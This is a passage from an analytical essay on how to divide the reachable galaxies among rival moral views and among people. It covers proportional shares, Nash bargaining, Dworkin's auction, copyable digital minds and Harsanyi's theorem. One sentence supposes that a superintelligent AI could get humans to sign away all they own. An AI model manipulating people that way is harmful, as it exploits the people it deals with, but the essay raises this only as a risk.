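Proportional shares ignore the stakes unless the owners trade. In the main example, raising the humanist share from 0.16% to 20% adds only 0.6 percentage points to the value of the outcome by the humanist standard, but subtracts almost 20 points by the utilitarian standard. The contrast is even greater if the planner is instead 99.9% confident in humanism. Proportional shares then leave the utilitarians 0.1% of everything, even though the humanists could reach 99.99% of their maximum with a tenth of the galaxies. Expected value on scales from 0 to 1 and Nash bargaining from a default of zero would both give the utilitarians about 90%.

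Lloyd replies that trade makes his approach sensitive to stakes in one way, because owners will give up influence over decisions that matter little to them in exchange for influence over decisions that matter more. The main example has no trade only because the utilitarians have nothing else to offer. The humanist owner, who holds 20%, would trade nearly all of it for any concession worth more than 0.6% of the humanist maximum. A promise that nobody would create miserable minds might be enough, and the utilitarians could give up very little by making it.

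This is a good reply where such a concession exists. Without one, the humanists keep billions of galaxies for an almost imperceptible gain. Even an owner with no use for the extra galaxies doesn't have to give them up. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss George, who could spend his savings on a car or on saving a child's life. He is fairly confident in a common-sense view that permits either, and has some credence in a utilitarian view that requires him to save the child. They conclude that he may spend the common-sense share as he likes, and welcome this because it keeps morality from becoming too demanding. By the same reasoning, if humanist value stopped rising at 1% of resources, the planner could leave the other 19% with the humanists or pass it to the utilitarians. That freedom is harder to accept here than in George's case, because it covers 3.8 billion galaxies instead of one man's savings.

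Lloyd's more radical answer is that nobody can compare 0.6% of one view's maximum with 20% of another's. If he is right, both the objection and the method of maximising expected value rely on a comparison that can't be made.

### The need for a common scale

The 0.16% result assumes that M, the importance of the best utilitarian future relative to the best humanist one, is 1. With other values of M, the best humanist share becomes

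x = √(0.25c/M) − c.

With M at 100, the humanists' share falls to about 0.015%. Once M reaches 25,000, they get nothing. If the humanist future counts 100 times as much instead, their share rises to 1.6%. The planner's credences are the same in every case, so they don't determine what M should be.

Some comparisons between views seem easy but are disputed. In their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord consider two kinds of utilitarianism that disagree only about whether animals count. It seems natural that saving a human life is equally important on both. Lloyd replies that it could just as well be more important on the view that counts only humans, since nothing else matters on that view.

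He thinks other pairs of views clearly have no common scale. Suppose the population grows from 6 billion to 24 billion while average happiness halves. Total happiness doubles, so total utilitarians approve and average utilitarians don't. If a unit of total happiness matters as much on the total view as a unit of average happiness does on the average view, the change matters 12 billion times more on the total view. A different exchange rate could avoid this but would give equally strange results in other cases.

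A planner could instead set the scale by giving every view the same range, as the scales from 0 to 1 do. But a view's range depends on which options she includes. Suppose she adds the option of filling every galaxy with torment, which is worth −1 to the utilitarians and 0 to the humanists. The utilitarian range is now twice as wide, so she must halve every utilitarian value to keep the ranges equal. The best humanist share then rises from 0.16% to 0.22%, although neither side would choose torment. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using only Pareto-efficient options to set the scale, which would fix this problem. But the best feasible future would still count as 1 whether there were 20 billion galaxies to fill or only one, and many utilitarians would say that this leaves out what makes the decision important.

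Allowing the larger number to count also creates a problem that philosophers call *fanaticism*, in which a view the planner considers almost certainly false decides everything because so much would be at stake if it were true. A planner with only 0.1% credence in utilitarianism should still give humans nothing if M is above about 100 million. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of a woman who devotes her life to insects because about 10^19 of them are alive at any time, although she is almost sure that they feel nothing.

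Nash bargaining doesn't need M, because multiplying all utilitarian values by a constant also multiplies the Nash product by a constant, which doesn't change which option is best. It also makes fanaticism less likely, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that an improbable view can still determine the choice under some defaults. They don't regard fanaticism as clearly wrong, so they are unsure whether making it less likely is an advantage.

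### Where the default comes from

Two people who negotiate usually have a real default, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that one person's moral views do not, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They consider several defaults and suggest choosing whichever makes the theory's advice most satisfactory.

One candidate gives each view the worst outcome it could get from any efficient option. In the main example that means zero for both, which leads to 0.16%. Another is the lottery in which each view has a chance of controlling everything equal to its credence. The default values are then 0.8 for the utilitarians and 0.2 for the humanists, and the planner maximises

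(0.2 − x)^0.8 × (x/(x + c) − 0.2)^0.2.

The best share is now 0.08%, half of what it was. The humanists do worse because a small guaranteed share is much better for them than a gamble on everything, so they are eager to settle. Lloyd notices the same effect in the banker's case. If the health view is averse to risk, so that value rises with the square root of spending, a lottery default cuts the health charities' share from 60% to about half. He sees no reason why a view should get a smaller share because it is averse to risk.

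With the proportional default, the humanists get 20%, about 250 times as much as with the lottery. Lloyd argues that this default is less arbitrary than the others because it follows from the idea that each view is entitled to a fair share of the planner's resources. But in the main example, bargaining leaves the default unchanged, so the result depends entirely on the claim that credence in a view should work like a property right, which someone who maximises expected value would reject.

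A bargaining theory also needs a rule for what counts as a single negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to donate $1 million to help homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, on which the donation choice matters far more, and common-sense morality, on which the choice about killing matters far more. If she considers both choices together, the Nash bargaining solution is to let the two die and fund the work on extinction risk, which is nearly ideal on both views. If she considers them separately, the solution is to toss a coin for each.

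The same problem could change the humanists' share of the galaxies by a factor of more than a hundred. A planner who bargains once over all 20 billion galaxies gives the humanists 0.16%. If she instead treats each galaxy as a separate choice between two uses, with the worst outcome for each view as the default, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's result for two-option cases implies an 80/20 lottery for each galaxy, and the humanists end up with about 20%. A planner who maximises expected value on a fixed scale avoids this problem, because she gives the humanists 31 million galaxies whether she decides all at once or one by one, as long as she remembers what she has already allocated.

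Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that the right unit is any plan the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions together, so she should. A planner who could commit all the galaxies at once should likewise bargain over them as a whole. But settling the galaxies might take billions of years, and if no one can decide that far ahead, the humanists' share would depend on how many galaxies people can plan for at a time.

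## Equal shares for people and communities

The owners in Lloyd's proposal are imaginary, and the size of each one's share depends on how confident the planner is in the moral view it represents. Another approach is to give the shares to real people. Everyone would have a claim to an equal part of the resources because they are a person, and nobody would have to approve of their values first. If 10 billion people divided Ord's 20 billion galaxies equally, each would own two.

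Giving everyone the same number of galaxies may not give them equal shares, because galaxies differ and people want them for different reasons. Someone who gets the Milky Way and a near neighbour may be much better off than someone who gets two galaxies at the edge of the affectable universe. An equal division therefore requires a way to judge when two different bundles are equal.

### Dworkin's auction

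In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined shipwreck survivors who want to divide an uninhabited island equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as money, and an auctioneer puts everything on the island up for sale. He keeps adjusting the prices until every item has a buyer and nobody wants to change a bid. The result should pass what Dworkin called the *envy test*, which requires that no survivor would swap her whole bundle for anyone else's.

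Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that the prices matter because the value of someone's share should reflect how much other people lose by going without it. A survivor who wants the only beach will pay little if nobody else likes swimming, but will have to give up most other things if everyone does.

A division can pass the envy test and still be unfair. In Dworkin's example, a divider converts all the island's resources into plovers' eggs and old claret, then hands out identical bundles. Nobody envies anyone else's bundle, but people who hate eggs and claret have a good complaint. Similarly, if someone turned every galaxy into hedonium and gave everyone the same amount, there would be no envy, but the scholars would get nothing they wanted. Auctioning the galaxies before they were converted would let the scholars' bids affect how the galaxies were used.

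Economists call the result of such an auction a *competitive equilibrium from equal incomes*. Hal Varian showed in 1974 that it is free of envy and Pareto efficient. It is free of envy because the budgets are equal. Alice could have afforded Bob's bundle, so she would have bought it if she had preferred it.

To prove that the division is also efficient, suppose some other division would suit Alice better and nobody worse. Her new bundle must cost more than her budget, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as they spent, or they could have bought it and used the money left over to do better. The new bundles would then cost more in total than the old ones, which is impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices. The proof assumes that everyone could always benefit from a little more money and that each person cares only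 about her own bundle.

### Bidding for a hundred galaxies

Suppose there are 100 galaxies, including the Milky Way, and two camps with 50 tokens each. The humanists want only the Milky Way, and the utilitarians value all galaxies alike. The humanists spend all 50 of their tokens on the Milky Way, which leaves the utilitarians to buy the other 99 galaxies for about half a token each.

Neither camp envies the other's share. If they swapped, the humanists would give up the one galaxy they want for 99 they don't, and the utilitarians would end up with 98 fewer galaxies. Equal budgets led to this 1/99 division, and no one had to rank human flourishing against bliss.

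Every whole-galaxy split from 1/99 to 50/50 passes the envy test, provided the humanists get the Milky Way. If an official gave the humanists the Milky Way and 49 other galaxies, for example, the utilitarians would have 50 and still wouldn't want to swap. Only the 1/99 split is also efficient, because the humanists have no use for the other galaxies. According to Pomona College, Dworkin's theory implies that nobody can say what an equal share is without a market. That seems too strong, since the official's split is free of envy and needed no market. But the auction finds the efficient split without an official having to know what people want.

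The utilitarians value the Milky Way at half a token, so the humanists could get it for as little as about 0.51 tokens if they bid as a bloc. The price rises to 50 tokens if they are fifty separate people with one token each, all of whom want a bigger piece of the galaxy, because they bid against one another until each has a fiftieth of it.

This matters if the humanist bloc has a use for its spare tokens. At one token per galaxy, it could buy the Milky Way and 49 others, then offer the 49 to the utilitarians in exchange for a promise never to create miserable minds. The 1/99 division therefore depends on the humanists having no use for distant galaxies, even to trade.

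The number of people in each camp hardly affects this result. If 90 humanists and 10 utilitarians hold one token each, the humanists still get the Milky Way and the utilitarians get everything else. Camp size does matter when both camps value resources linearly. If the 90 were in the knowledge camp instead, they would buy 90 galaxies and leave 10 for the utilitarians.

Sometimes no prices can match demand to supply. If two camps have 50 tokens each and both will accept only the whole of the Milky Way, both can afford it at any price up to 50, and neither can above that. They would have to take turns or draw lots.

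### Communities that people can leave

People who each own two galaxies could still live together in communities. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick doubted that any one kind of society could be best for everyone. He proposed a *framework for utopia*, in which people may found whatever communities they like and try to attract members, but may not force their ideal on anyone. A community could be a monastery or a commune, with rules that would be intolerable in a state, as long as its members joined freely and can leave.

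The right to leave also limits how badly a community can treat people. If a community takes much more from a member than it gives her, another community has a reason to offer her better terms. But Nozick rejected redistribution to achieve any fixed pattern of holdings, so his framework doesn't include equal shares.

Equal shares would nevertheless make it easier to leave. Someone who keeps her two galaxies when she leaves can expect other communities to welcome her, rather than starting again with nothing as she would after leaving a commune that owns everything. But a community can't count on keeping its resources if members can take their shares with them. A project that needs a thousand galaxies could fail because a few members changed their minds, and even communities that nobody leaves may underfund aims they share with others.

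Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes something like Nozick's minimal state for space. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a short universal code. The code would require settlers to respect property rights and forbid them from destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. To protect Nozick's framework, it would also need to guarantee the right to leave.

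That guarantee may be hard to give. Many galaxies are only just reachable, so by the time settlers arrive, the expansion of space will have put Earth permanently out of reach. Their descendants could have a legal right to leave but nowhere to go. For them to have a real choice, each isolated region would need several kinds of community from the start.

People might also lose the wish to leave. In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, a post announcing a scenario for the arrival of superintelligence, one reader objects to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics. Another replies that agreements to live and let live have worked better than most alternatives, and that dogmatic settlers probably wouldn't keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years. In a further comment, a reader asks what would stop believers from telling their AI assistants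 to keep them faithful, first as a display of loyalty and then because everyone else was doing it. This is a serious problem for the optimistic reply, because all the historical evidence that beliefs change comes from people who had no such technology.

### Current proposals for equal shares

The scenario behind that discussion is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. It recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and it has a supplement on dividing space, which the project classes as speculative. According to a comment on the announcement, everyone gets tickets worth, on average, a ten-billionth of all reachable resources.

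*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* describes more of the terms. People could sell their claims, perhaps after a waiting period. One plan gives 10% of resources to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also discusses releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium.

The scenario gives people an income before anyone reaches the galaxies. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports a "citizen's dividend" that starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. The dividend is tied to the production of computing power. It isn't equal worldwide. According to a news report on the broker Webull's site, the US government would pay adults outside America and China an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. An American would receive 160 times as much that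 year.

*Splitting the Sun Equally* proposes dividing the Sun's output equally among people. One ten-billionth of that output is about 4 × 10^16 watts, roughly two thousand times as much power as humanity uses now. Few people could use that much themselves, but anyone could rent their share to the highest bidder or, as a reader suggests, invest it directly in a project such as a colony at Alpha Centauri.

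For comparison, *If the stars were given out today* considers dividing the stars in proportion to present wealth, assuming 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. If private wealth is about $450 trillion, each dollar would entitle its owner to more than four million stars, and people with no savings would get none.

Even if everyone started with an equal share, a few people could end up with most of the resources if the others sold theirs. The critical post on *AI 2040* compares the plan to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received vouchers for state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few people had gained control. The post argues that the result would be worse with galaxies because resources buy computation and therefore years of life, so someone with one galaxy might die a thousand times sooner than someone with a thousand.

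The post therefore proposes banning all transfers, including long leases and use as collateral, the way many countries ban organ sales. But the ban would also prevent the trades that make equal shares attractive. In the auction example, suppose each camp held half of every galaxy and could not trade. The humanists would have half the Milky Way instead of all of it, and the utilitarians would have the equivalent of 50 galaxies instead of 99.

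One could let people trade space for other space but forbid them to sell it for money or property on Earth. The two camps could then reach the 1/99 division by trading, and nobody would lose their share of space to pay off a debt. This wouldn't fully satisfy the critic, because the humanists would still have given up 98% of the resources that could have extended their lives.

It is unclear how many people would sell. The reader who described the tickets thinks there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority, because everyone would own such an enormous asset. *On owning galaxies* raises the more basic worry that a superintelligent AI could probably find a legally binding way to get humans to sign away everything they own.

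### Expensive tastes

People with equal resources can be very unequally satisfied. Suppose Ann and Ben share 11 galaxies. Ann gets one unit of satisfaction per galaxy, while Ben, who enjoys only sculptures made from whole star clusters, gets a tenth of a unit. If they divide the galaxies equally, Ann gets 5.5 units and Ben gets 0.55. For them to be equally satisfied, Ben would need 10 of the 11 galaxies, and each would then get one unit.

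Dworkin thought that Ben should bear the cost of his own taste. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) explains that he wanted shares to depend on people's ambitions, such as their choices about saving, consumption and work, but not on their natural endowments. Someone who needs a wheelchair is therefore in a different position from someone who wants a sculpture.

A human body is an endowment in this sense, because humans don't choose to need food. In the earlier energy example, supporting a human took 120 times as much energy as supporting a digital mind. Dworkin handled disability by asking how much insurance people would buy against it if everyone faced the same risk. Minds that didn't know whether they would be human or digital might well insure against being human. With a million digital minds for every human, raising human stipends to cover the difference would cost each digital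 mind about 0.012% of its own living costs. This supports giving humans extra resources for their needs, even if humans don't matter more than digital minds.

Dworkin left labour out of his island auction. If he had included people's working time, a talented surgeon would have had to outbid everyone who wanted her services just to take an afternoon off. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) argues that leaving labour out creates an inequality between talented and untalented people that an egalitarian can't justify. Human talent may matter less once AI does most of the work. But if digital minds are people too, their labour would be the most valuable resource in the economy, and dividing it equally among everyone would amount to dividing up the workers.

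Engineers could also choose what digital minds want. Shulman and Bostrom describe digital minds whose only preference is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button once. If society equalised satisfaction, such minds would need nothing, and anyone who wanted more resources could get them by building minds that were almost impossible to satisfy. Equal budgets remove that incentive, because a mind gets the same number of tokens whatever it wants.

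The envy test is easier to manipulate than a guarantee of equal tokens. Minds who want only fourteen stars will envy nobody, so a society could leave them destitute and still pass the test. *Reformulating Equality of Resources* argues that the test needs revision, partly because of the kind of preferences it uses. Until someone settles which preferences count, the guarantee protects designed minds better.

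### Copyable minds

Equal budgets instead give designers an incentive to create more people. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds have at least as strong a claim to a basic income as humans do, and can reproduce quickly, an equal stipend would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Sharing the money so that each payment does equal good would not save humans either, because the money that buys a digital mind a year of life might buy a human only a day.

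Suppose a government pays 10 billion humans $40,000 a year each, and a human needs at least $1,000 a year while a digital mind needs $10. One digital mind makes a copy of itself, and the number of copies then doubles every day. If every copy has an equal claim to the same fund, the stipend falls below $1,000 after 39 days and below $10 a week later. In practice, a shortage of hardware would slow the copying, but the stipends would help pay for more hardware.

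Votes have the same problem. In this example, the copies would outnumber the humans after 34 days, before the stipend had fallen below human subsistence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that democratic principles would then entitle digital minds to control the government, including its rules on property and welfare payments. Humans who had relied on their equal shares would need the copies' consent to keep them.

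Suppose fifty humanists have one token each, and the utilitarians begin to copy themselves, with a new token for every copy. The galaxy auction is more resilient to this copying because the humanists want so little and anyone can buy part of a galaxy.

| Utilitarian bidders | Tokens per distant galaxy | Humanists' part of the Milky Way |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 100% |
| 4,950 | 50 | 100% |
| 49,950 | 500 | 10% |
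| 499,950 | 5,000 | 1% |

The humanists lose nothing until there are 99 utilitarians for each of them. Beyond that, distant galaxies cost more than the humanists can pay for the Milky Way, so the utilitarians start buying it too. With 20 billion galaxies, the utilitarians would need to outnumber the humanists by about 20 billion to one before this happened, which would take only 35 doublings of their population.

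Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who create exact duplicates of themselves might have to share their voting power with them. Someone who made 999 copies would split one vote among a thousand minds. They rely on the limits on births described earlier to address the resources needed to support new minds. One could extend the voting rule to resources, so that the thousand minds also shared two galaxies and copying took nothing from anyone else.

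This solves the problem but makes people unequal. A copy with a thousandth of a vote has done nothing to deserve less than her human neighbor, and she would gladly trade her share for his. The rule gives each family of copies an equal share, much as two families with different numbers of heirs may receive inheritances of the same size. It is easier to defend if every copy still has enough to live well, and two galaxies could support an enormous number of digital minds. But greater wealth doesn't create more votes, so the political inequality would remain.

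The rule also needs to say who counts as a copy. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact duplicate might be another instance of the same person, who already has her share. But two duplicates who live apart for a century will have different memories and friends. In the discussion of the post against permanent inequality, its author suggests treating clones as part of one entity. If the rule covered only exact clones, people could easily evade it by changing a few memories. If it covered every mind that somebody deliberately creates, it would also cover human children.

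### Children, future people and animals

Children alive when the division takes place can have full shares, with guardians to manage them. Nozick thought his framework must include some way to make sure children learn about alternatives to the community they grew up in, because they didn't choose it. A galaxy held in trust until adulthood would also give them the means to leave.

People born later have no tokens and can't bid. If everyone alive in 2040 shared all the galaxies, later generations would depend on gifts and inheritance, and someone whose parents had sold their claims would start with nothing. Releasing resources in stages would leave some for later generations. But a community that expected each new person to receive a share in the next stage would have a reason to grow as fast as it could before then. A reader of *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* raises this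 objection to its plan, which would allocate everything within 1,000 light years first and leave each shell of space beyond that for a later process.

Suppose the first 10% of galaxies is divided equally among 10 billion people, and the next 10% among 100 billion people a century later. Each person gets a fifth of a galaxy in the first round and a fiftieth in the second. Anyone alive for both rounds receives eleven times as much as someone born between them. The planner would have to predict how many people will live in each century to equalise their shares, and that number depends partly on what she promises them.

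Animals can't bid. Guardians could bid for them, but equal shares per head would then give almost everything to insects. With 10^19 insects and 10^10 humans, humanity would receive about 20 of the 20 billion galaxies. Most defenders of equal shares would limit them to persons, beings who can form plans and make claims. Animals would then be protected only if others used part of their own shares to protect them, as in moral trade.

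Shulman and Bostrom report a dispute over whether humans have "full moral status", which no being could exceed, or whether status comes in degrees, as the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues. If Kagan is right and status depends on psychological capacities, some digital minds could have a higher status than humans, and an equal share might be too little for them.

Equal shares are harder to apply when minds differ in size. A single digital mind could have more computing power than all human brains combined, yet it would receive one share. If its owner instead ran a trillion small minds on the same hardware, and each qualified as a person, they would receive a trillion shares. Rules about copying don't cover this case, because the small minds could all be different.

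## Whether a split avoids weighing one good against another

In the galaxy auction, nobody had to rank human flourishing against bliss to justify the division that equal budgets produced. Much of the appeal of splitting is that each camp gets something and no one has to say how much one good matters compared with another. But giving humanists 1% of all resources instead of 0.01% leaves less for utilitarians, and a critic can ask why the humanists' gain was worth that loss. The critic suspects that every split depends on weights, even if the planner doesn't state them.

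### The hidden-weight argument

The critic's case has five steps:

1. The planner chooses a Pareto-efficient split.
2. The outcomes she could have chosen form a *convex* set, which means that any mixture of two available outcomes is also available.
3. For every efficient outcome in a convex set, there are weights at which no other outcome has a higher weighted sum of the camps' values.
4. Someone who chooses that outcome treats the camps' goods as having those weights.
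5. So the planner has weighed one good against another.

Step 3 is a theorem that can be seen on a graph where a point's distance to the right shows how good an outcome is for the utilitarians and its height shows how good it is for the humanists. The efficient outcomes lie along the upper right edge of the set. If the set is convex, this edge never bends inwards, so one can lay a ruler against it at any point without cutting into the set. For one pair of weights, every point along the ruler has the same weighted sum and every point behind it has a lower one. The ruler's slope gives the ratio of these weights.

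When both camps' values are linear, the edge of the set of possible outcomes is a straight line. Along it, the values of the utilitarian and knowledge camps always add up to 1, so every split has the same weighted sum when the weights are equal. If the planner thought pleasure even slightly more important than knowledge, the weighted sum would be highest with everything going to pleasure. An equal split therefore implies equal weights, but so does a 90/10 split, so the weights can't explain why she chose one over the other.

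Steps 1 and 2 can both fail. Suppose humanist value stopped rising at 1% of resources and the humanists held 20% anyway. This split would be optimal only if the utilitarians' weight were zero. The planner would avoid the argument, but only by leaving 19% of all galaxies with people who gain nothing from them.

The set of achievable values isn't convex if returns increase. Suppose two camps each value a share s at s², so that an equal split is worth 0.25 to each. The split is efficient, since neither can gain unless the other loses. But whatever the weights, giving everything to the camp with the higher weight produces at least twice the weighted sum. If the camps care only about expected value, both would rather toss a coin for everything, which is worth 0.5 to each. Allowing lotteries makes the set convex again, and the equal split is no longer efficient. A planner who refuses to gamble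 with all the resources can keep the equal split, and the hidden-weight argument doesn't apply to her.

Both conditions hold between humanists and utilitarians, however. The first galaxies benefit the humanists greatly and later ones benefit them less, so the edge bulges outwards. The argument then depends on step 4.

### The weight behind a small human share

Set the utilitarians' weight at 1 and call the humanists' weight w. Let x be the humanist share, and let k be the constant 0.00001 from the example of three camps, which determines how quickly humanist value levels off. A maximiser of the weighted sum would choose x to maximise

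V = (1 − x) + w × x/(x + k).

As in the expected-value calculation, the best share is where the humanists' marginal gain, wk/(x + k)², equals the utilitarians' marginal loss of 1, so

w = (x + k)²/k.

| Humanist share | Implied humanist weight |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00001 or less |
| 0.01% | 0.0012 |
| 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 0.32% | 1 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 20% | 4,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 |

A weight of 0.0012 means that the difference between the worst and best futures for humanists counts about 0.12% as much as the corresponding difference for utilitarians. With a weight of 10, a human utopia counts ten times as much as a universe of bliss.

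Shares of 0.01% and 1% are both small, but the second implies a weight on the humanists' view more than 8,000 times as high. At 0.01% the humanists have 91% of what they want, so further galaxies add so little that only someone who cared enormously about human flourishing would keep giving them more. A planner who gave the two views equal weight would give the humanists about 0.32%, or 32 times their share in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise.

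A planner's choice reveals less about her weights if she had few options. Shulman and Bostrom compared their compromise only with the two extremes. With the values used here, the compromise beats both extremes at any humanist weight between about 0.00011 and 11. The top of that range is 100,000 times the bottom, so picking the compromise from those three options reveals very little about her weights. The figure of 0.0012 applies only to a planner who could have chosen any share and thought 0.01% was exactly right.

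The weight also depends on how easily the humanists are satisfied. If k were 0.000001, a share of 0.01% would imply a weight of 0.010, about eight times as high. Nobody knows what k will be for people who can have galaxies, so even a planner with a precise share in mind could be badly wrong about the weights that share implies.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The hidden-weight argument matches weights to a single choice, so a planner's implied weights could change from one day to the next. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that supports a stronger claim, that one fixed set of weights should govern all her choices. The theorem leaves much less freedom than the proposal by the economist Abram Bergson that opens the paper, under which people may measure social welfare by a function of whatever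 form fits their own ethical judgements.

The theorem assumes that the planner and every individual each rank lotteries by expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. It follows that the planner's utility function is a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, possibly plus a constant.

The case of two linear camps illustrates the proof. Suppose the planner can either split everything equally or toss a coin and give everything to the winner. Each camp can expect 0.5 either way. If that makes both camps indifferent, the planner must be too. Because she ranks lotteries by expected utility, she must value the equal split halfway between giving everything to one camp and giving everything to the other. The same reasoning applies to other odds, so her value must change linearly as resources move from one camp to the other.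 *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) gives a general proof.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which "may be arbitrarily chosen" (*Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024). Its three assumptions even permit negative weights. Ruling these out requires a stronger condition, such as that the planner prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody. Even then, the theorem allows a humanist weight of either 0.0012 or 25,000. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) explains that comparisons between individuals enter Harsanyi's result through the weights. Under the theorem, the planner therefore needs an exchange rate between the camps, but she must find it elsewhere.

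Impartiality is a natural condition to add, and *Measure of Morality* (2025) treats it as a separate one. If the planner's ranking stays the same whenever individuals swap positions, everyone must have the same weight. But this condition applies only after someone has chosen a scale for each individual's utility, so it brings back the problem of finding a common scale.

The camps' own attitudes to risk may not provide the right scale, because the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem represent choices between lotteries and may not measure how well things go for anyone. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018), following a hint from the economist Amartya Sen, start with an independent utilitarian ranking that adds up well-being in cases without risk. They show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This connects the theorem to well-being but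 does not remove the need for weights.

Many people would prefer a guaranteed half for each camp to a coin toss that leaves one camp with nothing, even if both camps are indifferent between the two. A planner with that preference doesn't rank outcomes by any weighted sum of the camps' values. She must reject one of the assumptions, either that her own choices follow expected utility or that she should be indifferent whenever both camps are. Relaxing the second assumption only slightly would make little difference. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if a planner comes close to respecting unanimous preferences, her utility function is still close to a weighted sum.

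### Weights as the result of a procedure

A defender of splitting can accept this mathematics and still reject step 4. Suppose a mother leaves $200,000 in equal parts to two daughters, one of whom already has $900,000 and the other $100,000. If well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, an extra dollar after the bequest would raise the poorer daughter's well-being five times as much as her sister's. The equal split therefore maximises a weighted sum of their well-being only if the richer daughter's counts five times as much. But the mother splits the money equally because she thinks each daughter is entitled to half, not because she gives the richer daughter's well-being more weight.

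A planner dividing galaxies can say the same. If she gives each camp an equal budget because its members have equal claims, the weights her split implies are a by-product of a fair procedure. One can calculate them afterwards, but they played no part in her decision and don't reflect how much she values human flourishing or bliss.

The implied weights can vary widely with circumstances, which supports this reply. An equal split between humanists and utilitarians implies a humanist weight of 25,000. If slow ships cut the total to 20 million galaxies, and the humanists still wanted as many galaxies as before, k would rise to 0.01 and the same equal split would imply a weight of 26. It would be strange to conclude that the planner now cared about a thousand times less about human flourishing because ships were slower. She followed the same rule in both cases, and the weight changed because fewer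 galaxies were available.

The critic can answer that a planner with no stable weights may do worse than necessary by every camp's standard. In the earlier example of bright and cold stars, the utilitarians got 1.5 times as much value from cold resources as the knowledge camp did, and the reverse was true of bright ones. Splitting the cold resources equally maximises a weighted sum only if knowledge counts 1.5 times as much as pleasure, while splitting the bright ones equally does so only if knowledge counts two thirds as much. This inconsistency is why both camps could gain by trading. But the planner can fix the problem by letting them trade, without deciding which good is more important.

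Someone still has to choose the procedure's other inputs. For example, the first four rows of the table assume that the planner has 80% credence in the utilitarian view and 20% in the humanist one.

| Procedure | Humanist share | Implied humanist weight | What someone must decide first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining, default is a lottery over who controls everything | 0.08% | 0.06 | Credences and the default |
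| Nash bargaining, default of zero | 0.16% | 0.25 | Credences and the default |
| Maximising expected value | 0.16% | 0.25 | Credences and a common scale |
| Property rights | 20% | 4,000 | Credences, and that they work like ownership |
| Equal budgets for the two camps | 50% | 25,000 | Who receives a budget |

When maximising expected value, the planner sets the weights at the start, much as the pluralist with the 60/40 mixture did. The other procedures arguably produce weights only as by-products. But the highest weight in the table is about 400,000 times the lowest, so a planner who knows what each procedure would produce can get almost any weighting she likes by choosing the right procedure.

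Whether the planner is implicitly weighing the goods depends on why she chooses a procedure. If she gives everyone an equal budget because they are equals, and would do so even if the galaxies went to uses she considered pointless, she is judging people's claims rather than their goods. If she instead adjusts the default until the humanists get a share that seems right to her, her sense of how much each good matters has shaped the result. There is nothing wrong with this, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend something close to it when they suggest picking whichever default makes the theory's advice most satisfactory.

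A procedure that does without such inputs and uses only each camp's ranking of the options runs into the economist Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. As *Welfarist Control Design* explains, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting three modest conditions. The rule must follow unanimous preferences, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and not let any one person's ranking always prevail. Auctions avoid this result partly because they select one division without ranking the rest, and partly because they rely on budgets, which are not part of anyone's preferences.

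The camps' rankings of lotteries can give a procedure more information. *Quantifying Inefficiency* derives a unique set of weights from these rankings alone. Shulman and Bostrom raise three objections to methods that use only the structure of preferences to give every agent an equal say. First, a digital thermostat could count as much as a psychologically complex mind. Second, the methods leave out the emotional signs by which people judge how strongly someone wants something. Third, they give powerful agents no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful may see no reason to cooperate.

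Basing weights on bargaining power would solve the last problem, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". It also gives no guidance to people who want to help the vulnerable regardless of how much power the vulnerable have. Even a procedure that takes its weights from preferences therefore needs a view of whose preferences count and why.

### How many camps are there?

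Equal shares for camps depend on how the camps are counted. With utilitarians, humanists and the knowledge camp, each gets a third. If the knowledge camp then divides into people who want to understand nature and people who want to understand mathematics, there are four camps with a quarter each. The former members of the knowledge camp now hold half of everything, although nobody's values have changed.

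If one of n camps divides into m parts, its members' combined share rises from 1/n to m/(n + m − 1). A camp that starts with a third can get 83% by dividing into ten. The other camps would have to divide too to protect their shares, and the result would depend on which camp was best at inventing differences among its own members.

A pluralist who divides resources equally among goods has the same problem even if she is the only person involved. Lists of the goods that make a life go well commonly include knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation. If each of these gets an equal share, friendship gets 20%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that friendship might reduce to loyalty, mutual understanding and a history of interaction. If she counts these as three separate goods, her list has seven goods and the three together get 43%, more than double the weight she gave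 friendship.

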